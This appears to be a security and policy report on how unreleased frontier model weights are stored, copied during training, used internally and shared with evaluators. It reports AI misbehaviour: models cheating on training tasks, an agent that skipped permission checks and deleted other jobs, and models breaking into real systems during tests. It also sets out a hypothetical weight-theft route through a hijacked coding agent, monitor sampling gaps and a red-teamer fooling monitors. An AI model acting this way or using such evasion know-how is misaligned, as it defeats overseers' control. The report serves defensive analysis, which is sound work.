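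How much more an early theft is worth therefore depends mostly on *a*. The speed of catch-up also matters, but less over the range of current estimates. If the equal open-weight model arrived three months after release instead of six, with *a* still at 0.5, a theft at month 0 would be worth 3.5 units and one at month 2 would be worth 1.5, which raises the ratio between them from 1.7 to 2.3. Keeping the gap at six months and raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the ratio from 1.7 to 4.3.

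The same model can have a different *a* for each thief, depending partly on how much of what the thief wants is blocked by the provider's safeguards. A company that wants help with ordinary programming can buy nearly all of that help from the provider, so *a* is high. For a criminal who wants to generate cyberattacks that the public version's safeguards block, *a* is low, and the weights would be almost as useful after release as before.

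The example leaves out the time a thief needs to get the model running. With *a* = 0.5, a thief who steals the weights at month 0 and spends two months setting them up gets 3 units, no more than someone who steals them on release day and can use them at once. An unfinished checkpoint would also reduce the value of early theft, while lasting research gains would increase it. A thief would also have to consider the chance of success, which may be quite different at month 0 and month 5.

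The example also doesn't account for a newer model. In *AI 2027*, China's leaders wonder in mid-2026 whether to steal Agent-1 at once or wait for a better model. They expect to succeed only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security, but it may also do so while they wait. Real developers nearly always have an unreleased model too, so a thief who could break in at month 5 might find that the most valuable weights belonged to the next model, which nobody outside the developer could use yet.

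## How does training create copies that need guarding?

Training a frontier model leaves complete copies of its weights on many machines before any customer can use it. Some are checkpoints, which the developer saves in case something goes wrong. Others are on the machines that run the model during reinforcement learning, and researchers make more for experiments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish little about how they store and move weights, so most public figures come from developers of open-weight models and from companies that build training software.

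### Why developers save checkpoints

A large training run keeps thousands of processors busy for weeks, and some of them fail. *TierCheck* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, splits the recovery time into loading the last checkpoint and rerunning the steps completed since it was saved. Frequent saves leave fewer steps to rerun, but each save can hold up training. One remedy is to save to several tiers of storage, from fast memory to a slower file system that many machines share. The same saved state can then exist in more than one place.

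A developer may also want to undo training that ran without any technical fault. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits, which was possible only because it had kept one that was at least three days old.

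Researchers also use checkpoints to compare versions and start new experiments. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the developer of the Laguna models records the full history of every training run so that any researcher in the company can repeat or adapt it. Somebody outside the core post-training team ran the first post-training stages of the smaller Laguna model. Sharing runs this way speeds up research, but it probably also means many employees can start jobs that load a recent checkpoint.

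### What a checkpoint contains

Running a model requires only its weights, but continuing its training also requires data from the optimiser, the procedure that decides how much to change each weight at each step. A common optimiser, AdamW, uses gradients, which are the changes indicated by the latest batch of training data. For every weight, it keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. *LayerCheck* (2026) explains that each conventional checkpoint saves the entire model and all this optimiser data. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) adds that the optimiser data makes up most of the file and that a developer cannot restart training successfully without it.

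Many developers also store each weight at two levels of precision. A 2-byte number is precise enough for running the model, but most single training updates are too small to change it. The optimiser therefore keeps a 4-byte master copy of each weight, in which small updates can add up. For a model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), the sizes are:

| Data | Bytes per parameter | Total for one trillion parameters |
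|---|---|---|
| Weights for running the model | 2 | 2 terabytes |
| Master copy of the weights | 4 | 4 terabytes |
| Running average of gradients | 4 | 4 terabytes |
| Running average of squared gradients | 4 | 4 terabytes |
| Full checkpoint | 14 | 14 terabytes |

*FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) saved memory by using Muon, an optimiser that keeps one running average for most weights instead of two. Using Muon would shrink the trillion-parameter checkpoint to about 10 terabytes.

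For example, Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 has just under 3 trillion parameters, and Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, put its full training checkpoint at around 28 terabytes, or roughly 10 bytes per parameter. They used Adam, a close relative of AdamW, but stored its running averages in 2 bytes each. Saving one checkpoint at the speed of their shared file systems would have taken 75 to 90 minutes, so they wrote software that saved it two to four times as fast.

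Six-sevenths of the 14-terabyte file is optimiser data, which a thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need. Even a thief who wants to train the model further may not need it. Feng and Bertoncini trained a coding agent from Kimi K3's published weights, and within a day it performed as well as a model about a tenth of the size had after several days. The optimiser data matters most to someone who wants to continue the developer's run from exactly where it stopped.

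### How checkpoints accumulate

Storage grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints kept. Suppose a developer trains the trillion-parameter model for four weeks and saves a full checkpoint every two hours, making 336 in all:

| Checkpoints kept | Weights only | Full checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 terabytes | 14 terabytes |
| 10 | 20 terabytes | 140 terabytes |
| 50 | 100 terabytes | 700 terabytes |
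| 336 | 672 terabytes | 4,704 terabytes |

A developer would probably delete most of these checkpoints. If it kept the latest five in full and only the weights from one checkpoint a day, it would need 126 terabytes, less than 3% of the largest total. But it would still have 33 files, each with a complete set of weights. Deleting optimiser data saves a lot of storage without making the remaining files much less useful to a thief.

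Developers rarely publish how long they keep old checkpoints. They need only the most recent ones to recover from a broken machine, but behavioural problems can take much longer to notice. Anthropic did not discover that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on its training tasks until late in training, and a developer in that position might want to return to a checkpoint from weeks earlier. Checkpoints also remain useful for research after a run ends, and storing them costs little compared with training the model again. Staff therefore have little reason to delete old checkpoints unless a rule requires it.

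The risk of theft depends less on the number of files than on where they are stored and who can open them. Keeping thirty-three checkpoints in one well-guarded store is only slightly riskier than keeping one, since an intruder who can read the store probably needs only the best of them. Putting a single copy on a less secure system adds more risk. Old checkpoints also need guarding until anyone can download an equally good model.

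### How reinforcement learning spreads the weights

Reinforcement learning puts copies of an unreleased model on far more machines than storage alone would. The model attempts practice tasks, such as fixing a bug, and a program or another model scores the results. The training machines then adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely. After each adjustment, they send the new weights to the machines that generate the next attempts.

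*NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating attempts takes more than 70% of the time and suits different hardware from training. Developers therefore often run the two jobs on separate clusters, each with its own copy of the model.

The cluster that generates attempts can be much larger than the one that trains the model. Reflection, an American developer, trained its 501-billion-parameter model Beam with reinforcement learning for four weeks. It used up to 1,920 GPUs (the processors that train and run AI models) for training and up to 8,576 for generating attempts, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The number of copies depends on how many GPUs share each one. For example, if each copy used 8 GPUs, the 8,576 GPUs would have held 1,072 complete copies of Beam. If each used 32, they would have held 268.

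These copies change frequently. In Yao and He's much smaller experiment, a training machine with 8 GPUs sent about 260 gigabytes of weights to each of six running copies of the model after every step. Steps averaged 22.4 minutes, or about 64 updates a day. At that rate, a four-week run would send out about 1,800 versions. Each new version normally overwrites the last, so the versions don't accumulate as checkpoints do.

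Both clusters may have to stop during an update. *When Shards Fly* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which neither cluster resumes work until every receiving machine has installed the complete new version. Engineers can avoid the pause by loading the new weights alongside the old ones, but the machines then briefly hold both versions.

Idle GPUs are expensive, so engineers have worked to make updates faster. In *fabric-lib* (2025), Licker, Hu and colleagues sent a trillion-parameter model from 256 training GPUs to 128 others in 1.3 seconds. Earlier systems took 10 to 100 seconds for models of similar size. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), the technical report on the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, reports an update time of under 10 seconds. Moonshot's *checkpoint engine* software takes about 20 seconds to update Kimi K2, another trillion-parameter model, across thousands of GPUs. *TENT*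 (2026) reports tests with models of roughly this size on a 256-GPU cluster.

| Source | Model size | Where the weights went | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licker and colleagues | 1 trillion parameters | From 256 GPUs to 128 others | 1.3 seconds |
| *Every Step Evolves* | 1 trillion | From training machines to those generating attempts | Under 10 seconds |
| *checkpoint engine* | 1 trillion | Thousands of GPUs | About 20 seconds |
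| *TENT* | About 1 trillion | Hundreds of GPUs | Tens of seconds |
| Yao and He | About 130 billion | Six running copies on 24 GPUs | 15 to 18 seconds |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1 trillion | From one Amazon cloud region to another | 87.5 minutes for a full copy |

The last row is much slower because the weights travelled between distant data centres. A developer might accept the slower transfer to use spare GPUs elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues note that these can include idle GPUs that normally serve customers. An unreleased model could then run on the same equipment as the public ones. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a live test that sent weight updates over the public internet.

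Sending only the changes makes it practical to update distant machines. Only 1% to 2% of a model's 2-byte values change at each step, because most adjustments are too small to register at that precision. In tests with slightly higher rates of change, Jiang and colleagues made updates 12 to 40 times as fast as sending the full model. The method adds a copy of the weights, because the training machines keep the old version in memory to work out what has changed. Each receiving machine still needs its own full copy of the previous version to apply the changes to. But small routine updates should make a transfer of the whole model easier to notice, which matters for limits on outgoing data.

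How much this adds to the risk of theft depends on the layout. If every machine is in one data centre on a closed network, an intruder still has to get into that network, and may find only part of the model on any one machine. But the machines that generate attempts hold the weights in a compact, ready-to-run form, without the optimiser data. They also have to work with many other systems. The Laguna developer, for example, has several thousand containers (isolated environments in which the model's code runs) active at any moment. The containers need no copy of the weights, but they make the system more complicated. Thiergart considers complexity a security problem in itself and argues that the strongest protection would require radically simpler systems.

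### What each version would be worth to a thief

Pretraining produces a base model, which contains most of the knowledge that went into the run but has had little training in following instructions or completing long tasks. It is valuable mainly to someone who can provide that training, such as a rival developer. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a trillion-parameter base model, which learned much faster and performed much better than smaller ones.

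A helpful-only model is more convenient for criminals than the final version because it follows harmful instructions without further training. It isn't necessarily more capable, and a thief could train away the final version's refusals, so stealing the helpful-only version mainly saves that work. The saving is small for a state with its own AI engineers and larger for a group that has none.

Late checkpoints vary more. One from the last days of training may have nearly all the final model's abilities, but also faults the developer hasn't found yet, like the habits that led Anthropic to discard three days of training. Some developers also train abilities and good behaviour separately. Reflection trained one version of Beam for coding and other work with tools and another for alignment, then merged them. The first version probably had most of Beam's coding skill but weaker refusals than the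 released model.

| Version | What it can do immediately | What the thief may still have to do | Who would gain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Predict and continue text | Repeat the post-training | States and rival developers |
| Helpful-only model | Follow instructions, including harmful ones | Little beyond getting it running | Criminals without a training team |
| Late checkpoint | Most of what the final model can do | Correct faults, and remove any refusals | Rival developers, and states that can't wait |
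| Final model | Everything the developer trained it to do, except what it refuses | Remove the refusals, if they get in the way | Anyone who wants it mainly for ordinary work or research |

Versions without safeguards exist mainly before release because developers build and test a model before they finish protecting it. Pretraining comes before any training in refusal, and the filters around a model are of little use until it has users. Developers also need to know what a model could do without safeguards before they can decide which ones it needs, so Anthropic gives cybersecurity evaluators models with reduced safeguards. It also gives such models to some early partners who do defensive work. Once the model is on general sale, most users need only the protected version.

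Mythos 5 still runs without cyber safeguards for selected partners. Switching off a filter for an evaluator creates no new weights to steal, though it makes the evaluator's login more valuable to an attacker. But a helpful-only model is another complete set of weights, and the developer has to protect it alongside the original until someone deletes the helpful-only copy.

### Copies for experiments, compressed copies and staff machines

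Many experiments use models too small to be worth stealing. The Laguna developer trained about 60 models, each with only about half a billion parameters, every time it tested how to mix its training data. The results were more valuable than the models, since the mixture chosen this way raised scores on one coding benchmark by 43% in a larger test.

Other experiments start from a powerful model and deliberately make it behave badly. Anthropic trained a model comparable to its Opus series on 80 sets of tasks that it knew the model could cheat on. In simulations, the resulting model would break out of its test environment, attack other systems and give advice on making bioweapons when that would earn a high score. Anthropic made it to study how such behaviour develops and never meant to sell it. A research copy like this can be more dangerous in the wrong hands than the product, and the team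 responsible for it may be small and have no experience of guarding a release.

Developers also make compressed versions, which store each weight with fewer bits to save memory. The published files of Kimi K2 take up 958.52 gigabytes (Willison, 2025, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*), or about one byte for each of its trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the files would take up about half a terabyte. Compression can begin well before release. For instance, Licker and colleagues' system converted weights from 16 bits to 8 while sending them to the machines that generate attempts.

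The smaller file also needs fewer computers to run. Feng and Bertoncini could fit Kimi K3 on one server by storing much of it at 4 bits per weight, while the 16-bit version needed four. The compressed version's predictions differed from those of the 16-bit model in training by about as much as the uncompressed version's did. At least for this model, then, a thief would lose little by taking the compressed copy.

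Compression makes rules about staff machines more important, because half a terabyte fits on many laptops, though a laptop couldn't run a model of that size at a useful speed. A copy made for one afternoon's test can stay there for months unless someone deletes it. In 2025, Thiergart expected developers to stop keeping weights on researchers' own hardware and confine them to data centres. Since April 2026, Anthropic has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights, which also limits how many people can make such copies.

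## How does internal use of an unreleased model widen exposure?

When staff begin using a new model for everyday work, many more people, machines and programs can reach it than during testing. Testers mostly give the model predefined tasks in isolated environments, while engineers give it the company's code and documents and let it act on the company's systems. Most engineers can send requests to the model but can't access its weights. Even so, someone who breaks into their accounts may still get closer to the weights than any outside customer.

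### What changes when testing turns into daily work

According to Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), staff used Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable released model, for research, model training, security and safeguards. The model sometimes worked without a human operator. By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Axios reported that staff were also using Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 heavily.

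Every employee who uses a model has a login that someone could steal. Serving them all takes more machines, each holding at least part of the weights. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect, partly because it keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies. A coding assistant also has to read the company's code to be useful, so a stolen login may give the thief access to whatever the assistant can read.

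Agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, need credentials such as keys or access tokens for the systems they work on. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that these agents often had permissions comparable to those of employees. Many copies of an agent may run all night, and a thief who steals its credentials can use them without the agent. Models under test have also taken unauthorised actions on outside systems, so a developer can't assume that a human attacker is behind every misuse of a credential.

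Anthropic concluded in early April, about five weeks after staff started using Mythos Preview, that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. The model was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Staff were also using so many autonomous agents that existing ways of controlling and monitoring access could not keep up. Anthropic put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Its defences therefore lagged behind its exposure for at least part of the time when only staff and a few testers had the model.

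### From sending requests to reaching the weights

An engineer who uses a coding assistant sends requests to servers that have loaded the weights, and doesn't need permission to open the weight files. A smaller group has that permission, mainly the people and automated accounts that run training, maintain storage or load models onto servers. At Anthropic, two people must approve access to weights.

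An attacker who takes over an ordinary engineer's account gets unauthorised use of the model, which may be all they want. They may also get a version with weaker protections than the one customers will use. Anthropic said in August that it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which implies that employees could still do so.

An attacker who wants the weights has further to go. One hypothetical route is:

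1. The attacker steals an engineer's login and sends requests to the model.
2. Through the engineer's coding agent, the attacker reads internal code and learns which machines hold the weights and which programs load them.
3. The attacker has the agent propose a small change to one of those programs. If the change passes review, the attacker's code runs on machines that hold the weights.
4. That code copies the weights and sends them out slowly enough to avoid notice.

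Developers can block this route at several points. Anthropic automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code, and its computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default. But the attacker needs only an ordinary engineer's permissions until the third step, and an agent with broad permissions makes the second and third steps easier.

Instead of stealing a login, an attacker can use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or file for an agent to read and obey. Anthropic considered whether outsiders could hijack its less restricted agents this way to get help with biological weapons, and thought it extremely unlikely. It argued that if hijacking worked reliably, criminals would already be using it on a large scale to get free use of models for ordinary work. That is decent evidence that criminals can't hijack agents reliably enough to make a business of it, but weaker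 evidence that a spy couldn't succeed, because a spy needs to hijack only one agent at one company, once.

A hypothetical example shows how much the barrier between requests and weights matters. Suppose 20 accounts can reach the weights and 1,000 others can only send requests. Each has an independent 0.1% chance of being compromised before the model's release. The chance that at least one of the 20 is compromised is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. For the 1,000, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If one in 50 of those compromises lets the attacker reach the weights, the 1,000 accounts add another 2% chance of weight theft, about as much as the 20 accounts with direct access.

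| Staff who can send requests | Break-ins that lead to the weights | Chance of unauthorised use through these accounts | Added chance of weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 63% | 2% |
| 500 | 1 in 50 | 39% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 63% | 0.2% |

Halving the number of users halves the added risk of weight theft. Making the barrier ten times as strong cuts that risk by 90% but doesn't reduce unauthorised use. The calculation assumes that break-ins are independent, which is optimistic because a single flaw in a shared login system could expose all 1,000 accounts at once.

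### How much internal use does Anthropic monitor?

Monitoring could catch an intruder who is using a stolen account. Anthropic's main system for internal use is "offline": other Claude models read records of what a model has done and flag suspicious behaviour afterwards. rud.is lists the shares of traffic that these monitors checked, according to Anthropic's August report:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
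|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Actions with a significant effect, by common coding agents | Request and output | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Request and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Request and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

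An intruder's chance of escaping notice depends heavily on which software they use. If the sampling is random, ten significant actions through a common coding agent have about a 94% chance of including at least one that the monitor reads. For a hundred requests in the category sampled at 0.2%, the chance is only 18%. The monitor must then flag the behaviour as suspicious. A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to human researchers.

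Coverage has probably improved since then. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use with its frontier models, but it did not give new sampling rates.

Anthropic did not monitor some staff use at all. In one case in the August report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks, though offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all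 use of sensitive clusters. An intruder who copied files without deleting anything might have gone unnoticed.

METR also tested the monitors by having one of its researchers work inside Anthropic and play a misbehaving model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes, and current models do most of their difficult thinking in writing that monitors can read. METR therefore concluded that models would find the monitors very hard to defeat. This is less reassuring about human intruders, who can plan where monitors can't see.

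METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* asked whether AI agents used inside companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it robust against a company determined to find it and shut it down. It expected robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. The four companies in the study took part voluntarily, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, which limits how far the result applies to developers less willing to be examined.

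### What insiders have taken

Insiders can steal material using access they already have. The best-documented case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a federal jury in San Francisco convicted in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to US prosecutors, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account in 2022 and 2023, while secretly involved with two technology companies in China. He pasted text into a notes app on his work laptop and saved it as PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

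Ding took designs and technical know-how, not a model's weights. The material described Google's AI chips, the computer systems that use them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. In another trade secrets case, filed in 2025, the AI company xAI alleged that a former engineer had copied confidential files around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI.

One would expect this pattern from how companies divide access, since many engineers must read designs and code to do their jobs, while few need to copy weights. But public cases include only thefts that somebody noticed and took to court, so they don't rule out insider theft of weights.

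Internal models could make this kind of theft easier. Ding had to find the useful documents himself, but an insider with an assistant connected to the same files could ask it to find and summarise them. The company would have a record of these requests only if it logged that employee's use of the assistant.

Anthropic's current standard for protecting weights covers criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders. Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet protect against such insiders. RAND's SL3 should stop insiders, though RAND was considering those with more ordinary means.

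Staff sometimes disclose information for reasons other than profit. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who warned that AI's power was outgrowing human control. Competitors may learn something about unreleased models from such warnings, but the public also learns about risks it could not otherwise know about. If a company treated every conversation with a journalist as a security breach, the public would lose that benefit, and the policy would probably do little to stop spies.

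### Why protections tied to public release miss internal use

Many safety measures were designed around a model's public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, argued that this creates a serious blind spot. If a company applies its tests and safeguards only before public release, its staff may already have been relying on the model for months when those checks begin, and a model that is never released may never be subject to them.

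According to the report, internal use differs from public use in three ways. An internal model may have weaker safeguards and broader permissions than the version customers get. People and other AI systems inside the company have privileged access to it. The company also uses it for its most valuable work, especially AI research. A company with a strong research model may prefer to keep it private, because each improvement helps the company get further ahead of its competitors.

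Stix and colleagues recommended that companies decide who may use each advanced internal model, and under what conditions, with levels of access based on need and possibly on security clearance. They wanted companies to test each model for scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend) before internal use begins. They also proposed an internal team and a separate oversight board to supervise that use. They drew partly on rules for dangerous pathogens and new chemicals, which restrict laboratory work long before there is a product to sell.

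The argument applies well to theft, although Stix and colleagues concentrated on losing control of a scheming model and on a company gaining power unnoticed. They acknowledged that outsiders knew very little about how companies used models internally, so the blind spot was partly a reasonable guess. Their review of more than 20 legal texts also found that "deploy" could in most cases mean more than public release.

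Companies have since filled part of the gap. Anthropic, for example, reviewed Mythos Preview before wide internal use, and its risk reports now cover models that only its staff use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it considers is less likely to come from outside use than from use within the company. That argument is about models misbehaving, but the permissions and connections models have inside the company would also be useful to a thief.

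### What developers should disclose

Outsiders can't judge these risks without some information about internal models, and some of that information would also help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues tried to work out what a developer could safely disclose. They suggest four categories:

- *Capabilities:* how an internal model compares with the public ones, and how much computing power its use takes.
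- *Usage:* which tasks it does, how long it works without human direction, and how many changes to training systems a human expert reviews.
- *Safety measures:* what monitors the developer uses, and whether anyone has tried to fool them.
- *Governance:* which uses it forbids, and roughly how many employees have access, how senior they are, and whether there are different levels of access.

Disclosing how many people can use an unreleased model would be especially helpful for judging its exposure to theft. Exposure is very different if 50 senior researchers can use the model than if every employee can. An attacker would learn little from the total alone, but a list of names or job titles would show them whom to target.

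Details of usage could reveal a company's working methods to competitors, and details of safety measures could help people or misbehaving models evade them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the details confidentially to regulators and trusted reviewers. They also suggest delaying some disclosures until a model is released, but concede that a summary can't protect a company from embarrassment if a reviewer dislikes what they find.

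In its August report, Anthropic publicly admitted that its monitoring had gaps and could be disabled in simple ways, but it described the specific weaknesses only in an unredacted version, partly to keep them out of the data that future models will learn from. It also listed ten security controls for model weights and withheld its caveats about six of them, without saying which six. Such a list is of little use to a thief, but it also doesn't let outsiders judge how good the controls are.

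Confidential review solves this problem only if the reviewers see enough. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions. Reviewers who see only a report can find weak arguments in it, but can't check whether the monitors work as described. METR's researcher could check this because he had access to Anthropic's internal systems, but a developer has to guard that access too.

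### Should most staff be able to use the model?

The main argument for broad internal use is that it speeds up work. According to an Anthropic figure that Charnock and colleagues cite, Mythos Preview made staff four times as productive on average. The effect on research as a whole seems smaller. In August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Even so, a company that limited its best model to a few people would lose ground to competitors that didn't.

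Wide use also exposes faults that tests miss. Staff set tasks that testers would not think of, and real work gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. Mowshowitz doubted much of Anthropic's case for its models' safety, but thought a trial period of internal use was valuable if the company monitored it properly. A new model can also help with security. Since developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in the isolated environments where it trains and tests them.

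But these benefits don't all require the same access. An engineer can find many faults by sending ordinary requests, without an agent that can log in to a sensitive cluster. The agent that deleted other people's jobs did so because it had broad permissions and too few checks; the number of employees using the model had little to do with it. A developer could therefore let most staff use a new model early while giving its agents few credentials, and extend those credentials only where monitoring already works. That would slow some of the automated research that companies most want the new model for.

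Restricting the number of users makes more sense when the model's answers are themselves dangerous. An intruder with one ordinary login could get working cyberattacks from the model even if its weights are well guarded. The best time to restrict access is in the early weeks, because the developer is still finding out what the model can do.

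## What does early access for outside evaluators expose?

Nonprofits, companies and government institutes often use a new model in these same early weeks to test what it can do and how well its safeguards work. Few, if any, of these outside evaluators hold a copy of a frontier developer's weights. An attacker who broke into an evaluator's systems would more likely get a login to the model, records of its answers, or knowledge of how the developer trains and monitors it.

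### Grades of access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study for the British defence institute RUSI, distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends requests and sees only the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of what happens inside the model, and white-box access covers the model's weights, architecture, training data and development documents.

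The risk of theft also depends on where the evaluator works and whether the safeguards are on, so five grades of access are more useful here. One evaluator may have several grades at once.

| Access | What an evaluator can find | What a compromised evaluator could lose | Do weights leave the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests through an API | What the model can do and what it refuses | A login, and records of the model's answers | No |
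| A version with safeguards off | How much harm the model could do in the wrong hands | A login that also gives dangerous answers | No |
| View of reasoning or internal activity | Why the model acted as it did, and whether it recognised a test | Records that would help a rival imitate the model | No |
| Work in the developer's offices | Whether training, monitoring and internal use are as safe as the developer thinks | Know-how, internal documents and a login like an employee's | No |
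| A copy of the weights | Almost anything, including how easily more training removes refusals | The model itself | Yes |

Outside evaluators have long had access to models through an API. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final candidates for launch. "Receiving" a checkpoint normally means being able to send it requests. An evaluator's login is much more useful to a thief when the model's safeguards are off, because the thief could ask for working cyberattacks straight away.

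Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR read the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models for its study in February and March 2026. This reasoning is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, and developers often hide it from customers. It is useful for distillation because it records the steps as well as the answer.

A model's reasoning can also mislead evaluators. After Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic at first concluded from the models' reasoning that they had mistaken those systems for part of a simulation. It then reran parts of the tests with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity, the numbers they compute while working. Anthropic now thinks the reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. An evaluator who could only send requests, or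 only read the reasoning, could not have run all of these checks.

A copy of the weights would let an evaluator run such experiments without the developer watching and keep its test questions secret. Most of these experiments can also be run on the developer's own machines, so the copy mainly gives the evaluator more independence. It also makes the weights only as safe as the evaluator's computers.

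### What attackers got from METR

METR has published unusually frank accounts of its own security. In February, METR (2026) described how it protects unreleased models. Each gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can send it requests or see its output. Staff log in with phishing-resistant credentials, mostly from approved devices, and METR checks their backgrounds before hiring them. It also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, meaning an auditor found its controls suitably designed on a particular date. The certification is reassuring about ordinary criminals but is little evidence that METR could resist a state intelligence agency.

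The next month, an attacker stole one of METR's API keys. A researcher had been running AI agents on a personal cloud machine, behind a login page that a software bug had silently disabled. The attacker found the machine, got one of the agents to reveal the key, and used the key for three weeks. The attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, according to an August security update from METR (2026). METR didn't notice sooner partly because its staff were used to heavy use and strange error messages from testing unreleased models. METR also received no bill, because the developer had provided the credits for free.

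The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to anything sensitive. A key for an unreleased model could have done much more damage. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, $600,000 buys 60 billion tokens, a very large collection of answers for distillation.

In May, METR learned that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. They used AI agents to look for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into revealing their logins. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made some unpublished data accessible, including sensitive models' output that somebody had put in the database by mistake. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR believes the hackers never found it.

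Neither attack threatened any weights, because METR held none. METR considers information about architectures, training processes and release dates the most sensitive material it holds, ahead of API keys for unreleased models. That ranking makes sense if the thief wants to do research, because a developer can cancel a stolen key in minutes, while a rival that learns a training method can keep using it.

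### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

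A Chinese news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), gives more of the terms. The six can use roughly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with that team. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can demand that METR remove certain categories of information.

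OpenAI's programme followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, who work in a secure environment on the company's premises. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and the rules provide for "cool off periods". OpenAI promises them access to checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

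| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Access and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected unreleased models, checkpoints and training records |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its own software for analysing model internals; findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
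| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Requests to relevant checkpoints, plus records of training and monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with raw reasoning and at least one internal-only model |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the security terms. Transluce's staff work on site, using devices OpenAI provides. OpenAI approves each person beforehand and may screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

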